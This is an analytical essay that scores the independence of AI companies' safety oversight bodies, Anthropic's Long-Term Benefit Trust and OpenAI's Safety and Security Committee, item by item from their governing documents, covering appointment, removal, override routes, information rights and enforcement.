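The item on the final word covers attempts to reverse an individual decision. Schuett and colleagues describe a possible contract that would let the company's directors override an ethics board if they matched the majority by which it had voted. This would protect the ethics board less than it appears to, because if the directors are mostly executives and investors, they could vote unanimously to override even a unanimous ethics board. The codebook counts the matching requirement as a special majority only if it is harder to meet than the directors' ordinary vote. A body that only advises gets 0 on this item as well, because the company always has the final word.

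Of the items in the index, the mandate is the least clearly a measure of independence. Romelli keeps the price stability item but concedes that a strict objective might lower a central bank's independence, since the law then sets the bank's goal. A safety body's mandate has a more practical use in disputes. A purpose clause that clearly puts safety first prevents executives from arguing that a costly halt exceeds the members' authority, as they could if the clause gave safety and commercial success equal standing.

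Including the mandate has a limited effect on the overall average. If the other ten items average 0.60, a mandate score of 1 raises the average to 0.64, and a score of 0 lowers it to 0.55. Researchers who think the mandate item measures something other than independence can leave it out and report the average of the other ten.

### Information and money

Part-time members depend on the company's staff for most of what they know. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this problem for boards of directors, which are legally responsible for overseeing risk but get their information from the executives who run the risky activities. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. They can also withhold results, send them late or put the important finding deep in a long document, as Schuett and colleagues note in their work on ethics boards.

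Schuett's remedy is an internal audit function, a team inside the company that checks how well it manages risk and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. When Schuett wrote, frontier AI developers did not appear to have such a team. Companies must set one up within a year of listing on the NYSE. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about systemic risks to the board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues, but it does not specify who does the checking.

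An internal audit team helps a safety body only if the team reports to that body and examines the work it oversees, rather than, for example, revenue accounting. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them. The codebook therefore scores the safety body's own right to information and gives no automatic credit for an internal audit function.

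Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors may need into four kinds, and the codebook uses them to measure how far a right of access goes. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information comes from staff interviews, incident records and internal test outputs. Technical information comes from model evaluations, logs and code. Structural and procedural information shows how the company is supposed to work, but auditors need operational and technical information to find out whether it works that way. A right limited to policies and reports scores 0.5, even if it has no exceptions.

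Some exceptions are reasonable, because wider access to technical information increases the risk of a leak and customers have a right to confidentiality. The codebook therefore records who decides when an exception applies. A company that decides alone can cite security to refuse any awkward request. An outside lawyer or an agreed arbitrator could protect the same secrets without giving the company that option.

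Funding creates a similar dependence. The 1992 legal index had no item on the central bank's budget, but Cukierman and colleagues asked about it in their questionnaire on actual practice, along with who set the salaries of the bank's senior officials. Romelli's legal index gives a bank 1 if it alone approves its budget and 0.5 if the government approves it afterwards. For ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues recommend indirect funding and cite Meta, which funds the Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. Meta could still refuse to renew the funding, but it could not punish a decision by immediately cutting the board's budget.

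The documents should mention lawyers specifically. In a dispute over the body's powers, the company's lawyers act for the company, so members without their own adviser would have to rely on the other side's reading of the charter. The NYSE's rules on pay committees are a usable model. They let the committee hire its own lawyers and consultants at its sole discretion, and they require the company to provide appropriate funding, in an amount the committee determines. A safety body with the same right would score at least 0.5, and 1 if it also controlled its wider budget and staff.

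### Changing the body and enforcing its powers

In 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on AI. Some of the appointments caused protests, and Google closed the council one week later. Google could have done this just as easily whatever the members' qualifications, terms and access to information. Schuett and colleagues identify the same weakness in internal ethics boards, which senior management or the board of directors can disband at their discretion.

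Most governing documents can be amended, but not every amendment clause is an override route. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change Anthropic's Trust. Two need the trustees' consent, so only the third, a supermajority vote of the stockholders, counts as an override route. Coders have to read the amendment clauses of all the documents together, because a protected trust agreement gives the trustees little protection if stockholders can amend the certificate of incorporation that gives them their votes. Reversing a single decision is also an override route, but coders score it under the final word so that one clause does not count twice.

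A special majority earns 0.5 only if it is a real obstacle. If the founders hold half of the votes, they need one third of the other votes to reach two thirds, which may not be difficult when the company is doing well. To reach 85 percent, they need 70 percent of the other votes. If founders and executives already hold enough votes to meet the threshold, the code is 0, whatever the document calls the majority.

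The last item records who can go to court when the company ignores the body's powers. Only a right to make the company respect those powers earns credit, so a right to sue the body's members for neglecting their duties does not count. For example, the company and long-standing stockholders can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement, but that right is a check on the trustees and does not help them against the company.

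Even a binding decision may have limited legal force. Schuett and colleagues argue that an external ethics board cannot compel the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of refusal is liability for breach of contract. A company might accept that liability if it expects to earn more from a release than it would pay in damages. An attorney general with a signed undertaking is harder to ignore, so a code of 1 requires that someone outside the company can sue.

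### When strengths can offset a weakness

Once each item has a code, the researcher has to decide how to combine the codes. The simple average lets a high code on one item offset a low code on another. The minimum takes the lowest code and ignores the rest. The geometric mean, which multiplies n codes and takes the nth root of the product, falls between the two. The table applies all three to invented bodies coded on only four items, the last of which is override routes.

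| Codes | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The average ranks the body in the first row above the second, and the other two methods reverse the order. The average of 0.75 is hard to defend if the company can abolish the body by an ordinary vote. But the minimum gives the second and third bodies the same score, although the third has much better protection.

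The geometric mean seems a reasonable compromise only if no item is coded zero, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Changing the override item from 0.5 to 0 lowers the score from 0.84 to 0, so a disagreement between two coders over one clause could decide the result. Some researchers replace zeros with a small number, but the score then depends too much on the number chosen. The body in the first row would score 0.32 if 0 were replaced with 0.01, and 0.18 if it were replaced with 0.001.

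A better approach is to assume that every other item scores 1 and ask whether the overseen party could still get its way by using this clause alone. It could do so through override routes, by abolishing the body; through the final word, by reversing the decision; and through removal, by dismissing members until the rest comply or too few are left to vote. A code of 0 on any of these items therefore cancels the protection that the others provide.

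Other weaknesses leave the members with some power. A committee with no budget can still refuse to approve a release. Members appointed by the chief executive can become independent if nobody can remove them, just as judges sometimes rule against the wishes of the politicians who chose them. Poor access to information is harder to classify. Members who must approve each release can withhold approval until they see the evidence, but members who can only object within a deadline may not know there is anything to object to. Under such a deadline, access to information that is coded 0 can be as damaging as an override route, and the researcher should note this next to the scores.

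The codebook lets other strengths offset a low code for enforcement, although this is a borderline case. If nobody can sue, the company can ignore a decision without being taken to court, but it would be breaking its own rules and could not present this as an ordinary use of its powers. Members could make the breach public or resign. A power that takes effect by itself, such as a vote that elects a director, also needs less help from a court than an order to halt a release.

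Each body gets two results: the average of all eleven items, and the lowest code among removal, the final word and override routes. The average shows how much protection the documents provide overall, and the lowest code shows whether the overseen party has a lawful way around it. Researchers should not merge the two into one number. A body with override routes coded 0 and the other ten items coded 1 would have an average of 0.91 and a lowest code of 0, and either figure alone would mislead readers.

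The average weights all eleven items equally because no large sample or expert survey is available to set better weights. Subjects with more items therefore count for more. Four items cover the selection and security of members and make up 36 percent of the average, while information and resources together make up 18 percent.

### Unpublished documents, future powers and company summaries

Central bank laws are public, so a gap in the 1992 data usually meant that the law did not cover the item. A company, however, may have a clause that it does not publish. If the researcher can read the full document, they use company or trust law to fill any gaps. If the document is secret, they give the item a range from 0 to 1 instead of guessing a value.

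Suppose the codes for nine of the eleven items add up to 6, and the company hasn't published the documents needed to code the other two. The average is then between 6/11 (0.55), if both missing items are coded 0, and 8/11 (0.73), if both are coded 1. Dropping the missing items, as the 1992 index did, would give 6/9 (0.67), which is generous when the company chooses what to publish. If one of the missing items is removal, the final word or override routes, the weakest link also becomes a range that starts at 0.

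Partial information can narrow the range. If a company discloses that a change needs a supermajority of stockholders but does not give the percentage, override routes could score only 0 or 0.5, depending on how many votes the founders and executives hold. In the example above, this would lower the top of the range from 0.73 to 0.68.

The main score counts only powers in force on the scoring date. A second score can include later powers, with the date or event that triggers them. Morley and colleagues explain that the LTBT would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Under the codebook, electing one or two of the five directors earns 0.5 for decisions, and electing three earns 1. If the company controls the trigger, such as a fundraising round, coders should mark the second score as conditional,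 since the company might postpone the event.

Company descriptions are often clearer than the legal text but usually more flattering. Where the two conflict, coders follow the legal text and record the difference.

Often only a description of an agreement is available, not its full text. A summary by the lawyers who drafted the agreement is better evidence than a press release, but it is still selective. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic may withhold information from the trustees for certain purposes, and give customer confidentiality and clearly unreasonable expense as examples. Because these are examples, the agreement may allow other exceptions. When a code depends on a description alone, the researcher extends the range one step downwards, so that an apparent 1 becomes 0.5 to 1 and an apparent 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5. If the full text is later published, coders can replace the range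 with a single code.

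## Scoring Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from its documents

Anthropic rewrote its governance before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) needs two sets of codes, one for the design announced in 2023 and one for the arrangement in the prospectus. Between the two versions, the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, and the seven co-founders gained a majority of the ordinary stockholder vote.

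### Which charter is in force

The prospectus is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales, declared the registration effective on 18 November. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed at $83 a share.

Anthropic's new certificate of incorporation is almost certainly in force, and the 2023 codes describe an arrangement that it has replaced. The announcement does not mention the certificate, but a Delaware company can issue only the classes of stock that its certificate authorises. On the day the offering closed, Anthropic also sold 313 million shares of Class N, one of the five classes in the new structure, to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It had planned to issue the co-founders'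 special share immediately before the offering, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column for deal lawyers.

The older certificates, up to 2024, are also available in copies that Willison (2026) found and that Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, had obtained from the State of Delaware. Anthropic did not release the trust agreement, a separate document, when it announced the Trust. Several codes therefore depend on the account by Morley and colleagues, and each of these is given as a range that extends one step down.

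### How the trustees hold office

An earlier version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 but was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the time to revise the legal structure, and its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The appointment item does not count the board's choice of those first trustees.

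The Trust scores 0 to 0.5 on **appointment**. The trustees elect their own successors but must "consult with and consider the views of" the company's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues. A duty to consult scores 0.5, and the rule on descriptions extends the range down to 0.

The Trust scores 0 to 0.5 on **term and renewal**. Trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide whether they continue. The duty to consult covers appointments, so it presumably also covers reappointments. If so, the chief executive can comment on each trustee every year, but not vote.

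The score for **removal** is the full range, 0 to 1, because neither the company's announcement nor the lawyers' account specifies who can dismiss a trustee before the one-year term ends. This gap is more serious than most because a weak removal clause can cancel the other protections.

The Trust's code for **financial and employment ties** is 0 to 0.5. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and they hold no equity. A code of 1 would also require limits on payments and donations to the trustees' other organisations, and neither account mentions any. Each of the first five trustees led or had founded a nonprofit, such as the RAND Corporation or the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

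The missing limit on donations matters more now than it did in 2023. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven co-founders' holdings from the amended prospectus. They total about 1.70 billion shares, including some options and some shares that Dario Amodei only votes on behalf of others. At the offering price they were worth about $141 billion, so the pledge could eventually release more than $100 billion. A trustee who runs a charity could reasonably hope for some of that money without owning any shares. An adequate rule would have to cover personal donations from the founders as well as donations from the company.

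### What the trustees can decide and find out

The Trust scores 0 to 0.5 on **decisions** in 2023. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, which earns 0.5. At the same time, Anthropic created another seat for its newer investors to fill. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which earns nothing on this item because it did not let them block those actions.

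The 2023 design also provided that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years "in any event", so Anthropic could not postpone the change by delaying a funding round. The second score includes future powers, so it can count this majority without marking it as conditional, which raises the code to between 0.5 and 1.

The Trust scores 0.5 to 1 on **final word**. Only the holder of the Class T stock elects and removes the directors in the seats assigned to that class. Under Delaware law, other stockholders generally cannot remove those directors without cause, so an ordinary vote of investors or founders cannot undo the trustees' choice. The score covers only the choice of directors.

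**Mandate: 0.5.** The Trust must ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances the financial interests of stockholders" with the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The wording of the company's purpose has changed once, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 certificate, according to Willison, to humanity's long-term benefit in later versions. Neither wording gives safety priority over profit when the two conflict. This code needs no range because the certificate is available and Delaware law requires the balancing.

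The Trust scores 0 to 0.5 on **access to information**. An agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose, subject to exceptions. Morley and colleagues mention no arbitrator or other neutral person who would settle a dispute over a refused request.

The Trust scores 0 to 0.5 on **budget, staff and lawyers**. The same agreement covers resources, so the trustees can presumably ask for money to pay an adviser. That is weaker than having a budget, and Anthropic can refuse a request whose cost "manifestly exceeds the benefit", which rules out a score of 1.

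**Enforcement scores 0.5.** The trustees hold stock, and Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any stockholder's claim that a director was wrongly elected or removed, so the trustees can defend their main power in court. The score is below 1 because no independent outsider has a known right to do the same.

### Changing the Trust over the trustees' objections

Under the 2023 design, the trustees and the company's directors could amend the Trust by agreement only until the trustees could elect a majority of the board. Without this limit, the trustees could have rewritten the Trust with directors they had chosen themselves.

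Stockholders could also change it without the trustees if they reached either of two majorities set out in the certificate, which Stein-Perlman quotes in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The first requires a set share of the founders' voting common stock, at least half of the Series A preferred stock held by early investors, and at least 75 percent of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The second requires 85 percent of all votes, not counting the Trust's.

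The first majority required the agreement of the founders and most of the investors. The second required 85 percent of the votes, so investors could act without the founders only if the founders held 15 percent or less. If the founders held 10 percent, the others would have needed about 94 percent of the remaining votes. The code for override routes is 0.5 because these are real obstacles, and founders and executives could not meet either threshold on their own unless they held 85 percent of the votes.

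Anthropic's public description of its "failsafe" did not seem to fit the clause, and Stein-Perlman suggested that the description might refer to the trust agreement instead. However, Morley and colleagues write that the certificate, the trust agreement and the other main agreements share one harmonised set of amendment processes. The thresholds may also have changed, because Anthropic amended its certificate more than once between 2021 and 2024.

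The other doubt, if borne out, would raise the Trust's score. Stein-Perlman read one article of the certificate as keeping the Class T stock in existence unless the Trust chose to convert it, though he admitted this reading "seems crazy". He also saw a tension between another provision and the article on amendments. If no stockholder vote could end the Class T stock, override routes would be coded 1 instead of 0.5, and the average would rise by 0.045. The reading seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees, so 0.5 remains the better code.

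### How the founders' share entered the drafts

Seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic submitted confidentially to the SEC are now public, and The Legal 500 compares them. In the first draft, the Trust held control through its Class T stock, and there was no founder share. A later draft added a single founder share (Class F) with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits.

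The change leaked before the filing. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported on 18 August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside stockholders. In late September, Reuters saw a draft that included the new share.

Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its seven members are the co-founders, and each has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the votes of at least three other co-founders to control the share. If the members cannot form a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock that the public can buy.

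The 50.1 percent has no expiry date, and it does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock, because the share's weight adjusts. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the process of ending it begins if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, the company takes the share back without payment. Five of the seven founders would normally have to leave before this process could begin.

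The founders also have ordinary votes through their roughly 1.70 billion Class A shares, more than the 1.13 billion sold in the offering. Class N stock, which large business partners hold, has no general vote.

If the founders' share counts in a vote to change the LTBT, outside investors can never gather more than 49.9 percent without the founders, which protects the trustees from a hostile group of investors. The same share also brings the founders much closer to any threshold they might want to reach. Counting it therefore makes the Trust more independent of outside investors but less independent of the founders, and both are part of the overseen party. The codebook has only one code for override routes, so it cannot record both changes.

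### Whether the trustees fill a majority of seats alone

Under the 2026 structure, the Trust's single Class T share gives it the power to elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. Founder LLC and the Class A stockholders elect the rest. If this description is accurate, the Trust scores 1 for decisions. Until a coder has checked the certificate, the score is a range of 0.5 to 1.

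One of the Class T seats, which Mowshowitz calls "trickier" than the others, may have different terms, and those terms determine whether the trustees can fill a majority of the board alone. On a board of seven, a majority is four seats. If one of the Trust's four also needed the consent of a committee that the founders control, the trustees could fill only three alone, and the correct code would be 0.5.

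The board's nominating and corporate governance committee is the candidate for such a role. Nasdaq, like the NYSE, exempts a "controlled company", meaning one with a majority holder, from needing independent directors to handle nominations. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. Anthropic's audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors.

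UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* and KSL both attribute Anthropic's controlled-company status to the Trust's power over the board, while The Legal 500 links it to the Class F share. If UA.News and KSL are right, the Trust's power over the board, which was created to check the executives, is also why an executive can help nominate directors.

A right to refuse a candidate would still be weaker than a right to choose one. If the trustees proposed a fourth director and the committee kept refusing, the seat would stay empty, and the board would have three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by the other stockholders. Because a tied vote fails, the founders' side could not pass a motion against the Trust's directors. But the deadlock would favour whoever already runs the company, since the Trust's directors could not replace the chief executive.

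### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz claims that founders and employees can overrule the Trust. If so, the likely means is the Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz describes those votes as almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. The Class E stock disappears when the Class F share does.

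The claim is plausible, but it depends on three facts missing from his conclusion: the majority needed to change the Class T rights, whether the Class F share counts at its full 50.1 percent in that vote, and how many Class E votes exist. Libnanews notes only that the Class T stock has its own amendment conditions. Those conditions should be in the new certificate.

With the Class F share counted in full, the founders would need about a third of the other votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, half to reach three quarters and 70 percent to reach 85 percent. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these votes, and friendly employees might supply much of the rest.

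The codebook does not count ordinary employees as part of the overseen party, so a vote that the founders can win only with employees' support would earn 0.5. This may be generous, because employees work for the executives and many own stock. In November 2023, OpenAI employees helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. But if charitable pledges determine votes, the employees with the most votes are those who have promised to give away the most, and they may care more about the mission than the share price.

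Override routes in the 2026 charter score 0 to 0.5, because the score would be 0 if the founders and executives could meet the threshold without ordinary employees.

### The scores

The 2026 column keeps the 2023 codes for the trustees' position, information and resources. Anthropic's July 2026 description of the Trust is consistent with the earlier design.

| Item | 2023 design | 2026 charter | Main reason for the code |
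|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | Trustees choose successors after consulting the company |
| Term and renewal | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | One-year terms, renewed by the other trustees |
| Removal | 0–1 | 0–1 | No account of who can dismiss a trustee |
| Financial and employment ties | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | No equity, but no known limit on donations |
| Decisions it can make alone | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | One of five directors at first, later a majority |
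| Final word | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | Other stockholders cannot remove the Trust's directors by ordinary vote |
| Mandate | 0.5 | 0.5 | Public benefit balanced against profit |
| Access to information | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | Broad right to ask, with exceptions |
| Budget, staff and lawyers | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | Resources on request |
| Override routes | 0.5 | 0–0.5 | Stockholder supermajority; new threshold unconfirmed |
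| Enforcement | 0.5 | 0.5 | Trustees can sue as stockholders, outsiders cannot |
| **Average of all items** | **0.18–0.59** | **0.18–0.64** | |
| **Lowest of removal, final word and override** | **0–0.5** | **0–0.5** | |

Counting the promised board majority gives the 2023 design a second score of 0.23 to 0.64. Most of the gain in the 2026 column therefore comes from a power that the Trust was already due to receive.

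The ranges are wide mainly because the codebook does not assume that descriptions are accurate. If every description proved accurate and override routes were scored 0.5, removal would be the only unknown, and the 2026 average would lie between 0.55 and 0.64. If the founders could meet the override threshold alone, the average would lie between 0.50 and 0.59. In that case the lowest code would be 0, and the founders could remove the trustees' other protections whenever they chose.

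The disputed seat changes the average by only 0.045. If the certificate lets the trustees fill four of the seven seats alone, decisions are coded 1 and the range is 0.23 to 0.64. If it lets them fill only three alone, decisions are coded 0.5 and the range is 0.18 to 0.59. The difference is far too small to reflect the seat's importance, since it takes four directors to replace a chief executive. Any published average should therefore appear beside the number of seats the trustees can fill alone.

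Better documents would narrow these ranges more than better judgement would. SEC rules require the certificate and bylaws among the exhibits to a registration statement, and they should settle the seat, the Class E votes and the amendment threshold. Five other texts matter:

- the trust agreement, for appointment, terms, removal and amendment
- the agreement on information and resources, for who judges a refusal
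- any conflict-of-interest policy for trustees, for donations
- Founder LLC's operating agreement, for the decisions that need more than four founders
- the charter of the board's safety and risk committee

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts 33 exhibits in the filing. Any of these texts among them should replace the descriptions used for the table. The exhibits also show pressures that the codebook doesn't measure. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to avoid expensive delays, regardless of who elects its directors.

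When The Legal 500 compared Anthropic's drafts, the SEC had not yet published its letters to the company about them. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing such letters, which here means mid-December at the earliest. The letters could show whether SEC staff questioned how Anthropic described the Trust's powers.

### What the board's safety and risk committee adds

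The committee's two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are directors and have powers that trustees lack. Delaware law gives directors the right to inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to their role, while the trustees' access depends on an agreement with exceptions. Directors also vote on company decisions.

Narasimhan connects the two bodies because, as Anthropic announced, the Trust appointed him to the board. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience with products that need evidence of safety before they can be sold. If the committee finds that executives are ignoring a serious risk, a director the trustees chose will know, but his duty of confidentiality to the company may limit what he can tell the trustees.

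Nasdaq does not require a safety committee, so the board decides what this one may do and can normally change its members or dissolve it. The committee's security therefore depends on who elects the majority of the board. If the Trust alone fills four of the seven seats, the trustees indirectly protect the committee. If it fills three, the committee needs the support of at least one director whom the Trust did not choose alone. The committee may also give the trustees a source of information that the access item does not cover.

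### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics suspect that the LTBT may be powerless. They point first to the rule that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust, which Morley and colleagues describe as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Stockholders would have most reason to use it when the trustees had done something costly, such as replacing directors to delay a model. If stockholders overrode the trustees in such cases, the Trust would offer little protection. The critics add that the Trust works only through the board, and that the founders can direct most of the general stockholder vote.

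Anthropic argues that the Trust should be amendable because nobody had tried the design before. The company called it an experiment and said it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". Five people who choose their own successors could also make serious mistakes, and without a failsafe nobody could correct them. To guard against misuse of the amendment power, Anthropic made the majority required for an amendment grow as the Trust gained power. This safeguard is reasonable if the final threshold is high and the founders cannot easily reach it. Anthropic could have made its case much stronger by publishing that threshold in 2023.

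The case for founder control is separate from the Trust's independence, because any good intentions the founders have in 2026 do not make the Trust more independent of them. The prospectus calls the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" but warns that their control may lead to decisions against investors' financial interests. According to UA.News, the structure makes it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or to remove directors by stockholder vote. This should reassure anyone who worries mainly about investors forcing a careless release. But the founders also run a company that competes to release models, and the prospectus, as UA.News relays it, concedes that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

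Listing on a stock exchange may have made the failsafe harder to use. The old certificate counted all outstanding votes, so a stockholder who did not vote in effect voted no. A public company has many small holders who never vote, whereas a private company can telephone its main investors. If the new certificate kept an 85 percent threshold and counted the Class F share in full, and holders of three quarters of the other votes took part, the founders would need about 93 percent of those votes. With a two-thirds threshold at the same turnout, they would need about 44 percent.

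The Trust can elect and remove several directors whom other stockholders cannot dismiss by an ordinary vote, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it. The documents protect that power well against outside investors, but their protection against the founders is unproven and could be weak.

The balance will change again if most of the founders leave and the Class F share ends. The Trust will keep its seats, and Class A stockholders will elect the other directors. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause. Unless the certificate makes an exception for the Class T seats, the trustees would then lose the power to dismiss their own directors at will, even though the founders' votes would no longer stand in their way.

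## Scoring OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee from its documents

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has an explicit power to halt a release, but OpenAI has not published the documents that define how that power works. The codes below use the same eleven items and the same cut-off date, 20 November 2026, as the codes for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). They are based mainly on the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The full memorandum is public, so fewer of the SSC's codes than the LTBT's depend on second-hand descriptions.

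### From advisory panel to Foundation committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board. This version would have scored 0 on decisions and on the final word because it only advised.

The board gave the committee real authority in September 2024, when Altman left it and Zico Kolter became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee model launches together with the full board and could delay a release over safety concerns. The board recorded these powers in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024 (a resolution that every director signs without a meeting). The California memorandum defines the committee's authority by reference to this consent but quotes only one passage from it, and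 OpenAI has not published the rest.

Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have limited the nonprofit to charitable work in health care, education and science, with no role in AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and the structure that took effect in October 2025 kept the SSC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the proposal with the outcome and calls the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important change.

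The restructuring also changed the legal basis of the SSC's power. The nonprofit previously managed the commercial business, so a committee of its board could direct that business. Since October 2025, the business has belonged to OpenAI Group PBC, which has its own board, while the SSC is a committee of a separate corporation, the OpenAI Foundation. A committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another corporation, even if the first corporation controls the second.

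A contract fills this gap. The memorandum required the two corporations to sign an agreement giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI has never described that practice in detail. The attorney general receives the contract, but it is not public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in place.

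### What the committee can order

The SSC's clearest power is to stop a release, even if the model has passed the company's own tests. The memorandum also lets the committee require "mitigation measures", a term broad enough to cover delays, further testing and stronger safeguards.

The SSC's power over training is less certain. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so it can review how OpenAI trains its models. But it can require measures "up to and including" halting a release, and an order to stop a training run may exceed that if the phrase sets an upper limit. The committee can stop training as well if halting a release is only the most prominent example. The approval right supports this wider reading, since starting a dangerous training run plainly relates to safety. The contract should define the scope of "safety and security", and OpenAI has not said publicly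 how it interprets those words.

Internal use raises the same problem. The SSC's oversight extends to "deployment", which would normally include internal use, but the halting clause refers to "release". According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's policies also differ on this point. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, covers models in internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, mostly covers models that outsiders can use.

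The SSC scores 0.5 to 1 on **decisions**. It earns at least 0.5 because it decides whether a release goes ahead. It would earn 1 if every release went to the committee automatically under the unpublished contract.

The SSC scores 0.5 on **final word**. Executives cannot reverse a halt by themselves, but the Foundation's full board probably can, because it delegated the committee's authority and Delaware's default rules allow a board to take delegated authority back.

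The SSC scores 1 on **mandate**. On safety and security issues, its members and the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An executive could still argue that releasing a useful model quickly benefits humanity, but could not properly argue that a delay would cost too much revenue.

### Who chooses and removes the members

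OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) set up the Foundation as a non-stock corporation, so it has no stockholders, and the directors of such corporations commonly choose their own successors. By default, a Delaware board appoints the members of its committees and can change them by resolution. An SSC member can therefore lose the position by being removed from either the committee or the Foundation's board.

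The undertakings to the attorneys general give special status only to the chair, who must be a Foundation director and must not be a director of OpenAI Group. Kolter was the chair when the restructuring took effect, but neither state's terms would stop the Foundation's board from replacing him with another director who meets the same conditions.

Not For Private Gain listed ten Foundation directors in September 2026, and Altman was the only executive among them. The Foundation's board therefore counts as independent under the codebook's rule for parent boards, and its unrestricted powers over the committee score 0.5.

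The SSC scores 0 to 0.5 on **appointment**, **term and renewal**, and **removal**. Each range starts at 0 because the written consent or the Foundation's bylaws could give the chief executive a role, such as proposing members. A favourable clause in those documents would not raise any score above 0.5, because a board can normally rewrite the rules it made for its own committee.

The SSC also scores 0 to 0.5 on **financial and employment ties**. The public documents bar company directors from chairing the committee, but they do not bar executives or employees from the other seats. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not disclosed their details, and they are unlikely to be strict enough for a code of 1. Adam D'Angelo, a committee member in September 2024, is the chief executive of Quora, and Not For Private Gain describes Quora's Poe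 platform as a major OpenAI customer.

A separate undertaking requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, but it does not apply to the SSC. Employees and managers do not count as independent, and the board judges whether any other relationship could compromise a director. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten Foundation directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026 and lead Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers.

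### What an observer's seat gives

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear the directors' discussion, read their papers and warn them about a risk, but he cannot break a tie or help to dismiss an executive. His right to observe every meeting of the board and its committees also makes it harder for the directors to discuss a launch without the SSC finding out.

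The chair receives everything that the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any additional information the directors get about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described this more narrowly, as director information on safety and security, so a coder who relied on the newspaper would have understated the right. Even the wider version covers only information that reaches the company's directors. If a manager never tells the board about a failed test, this clause doesn't entitle the chair to the result.

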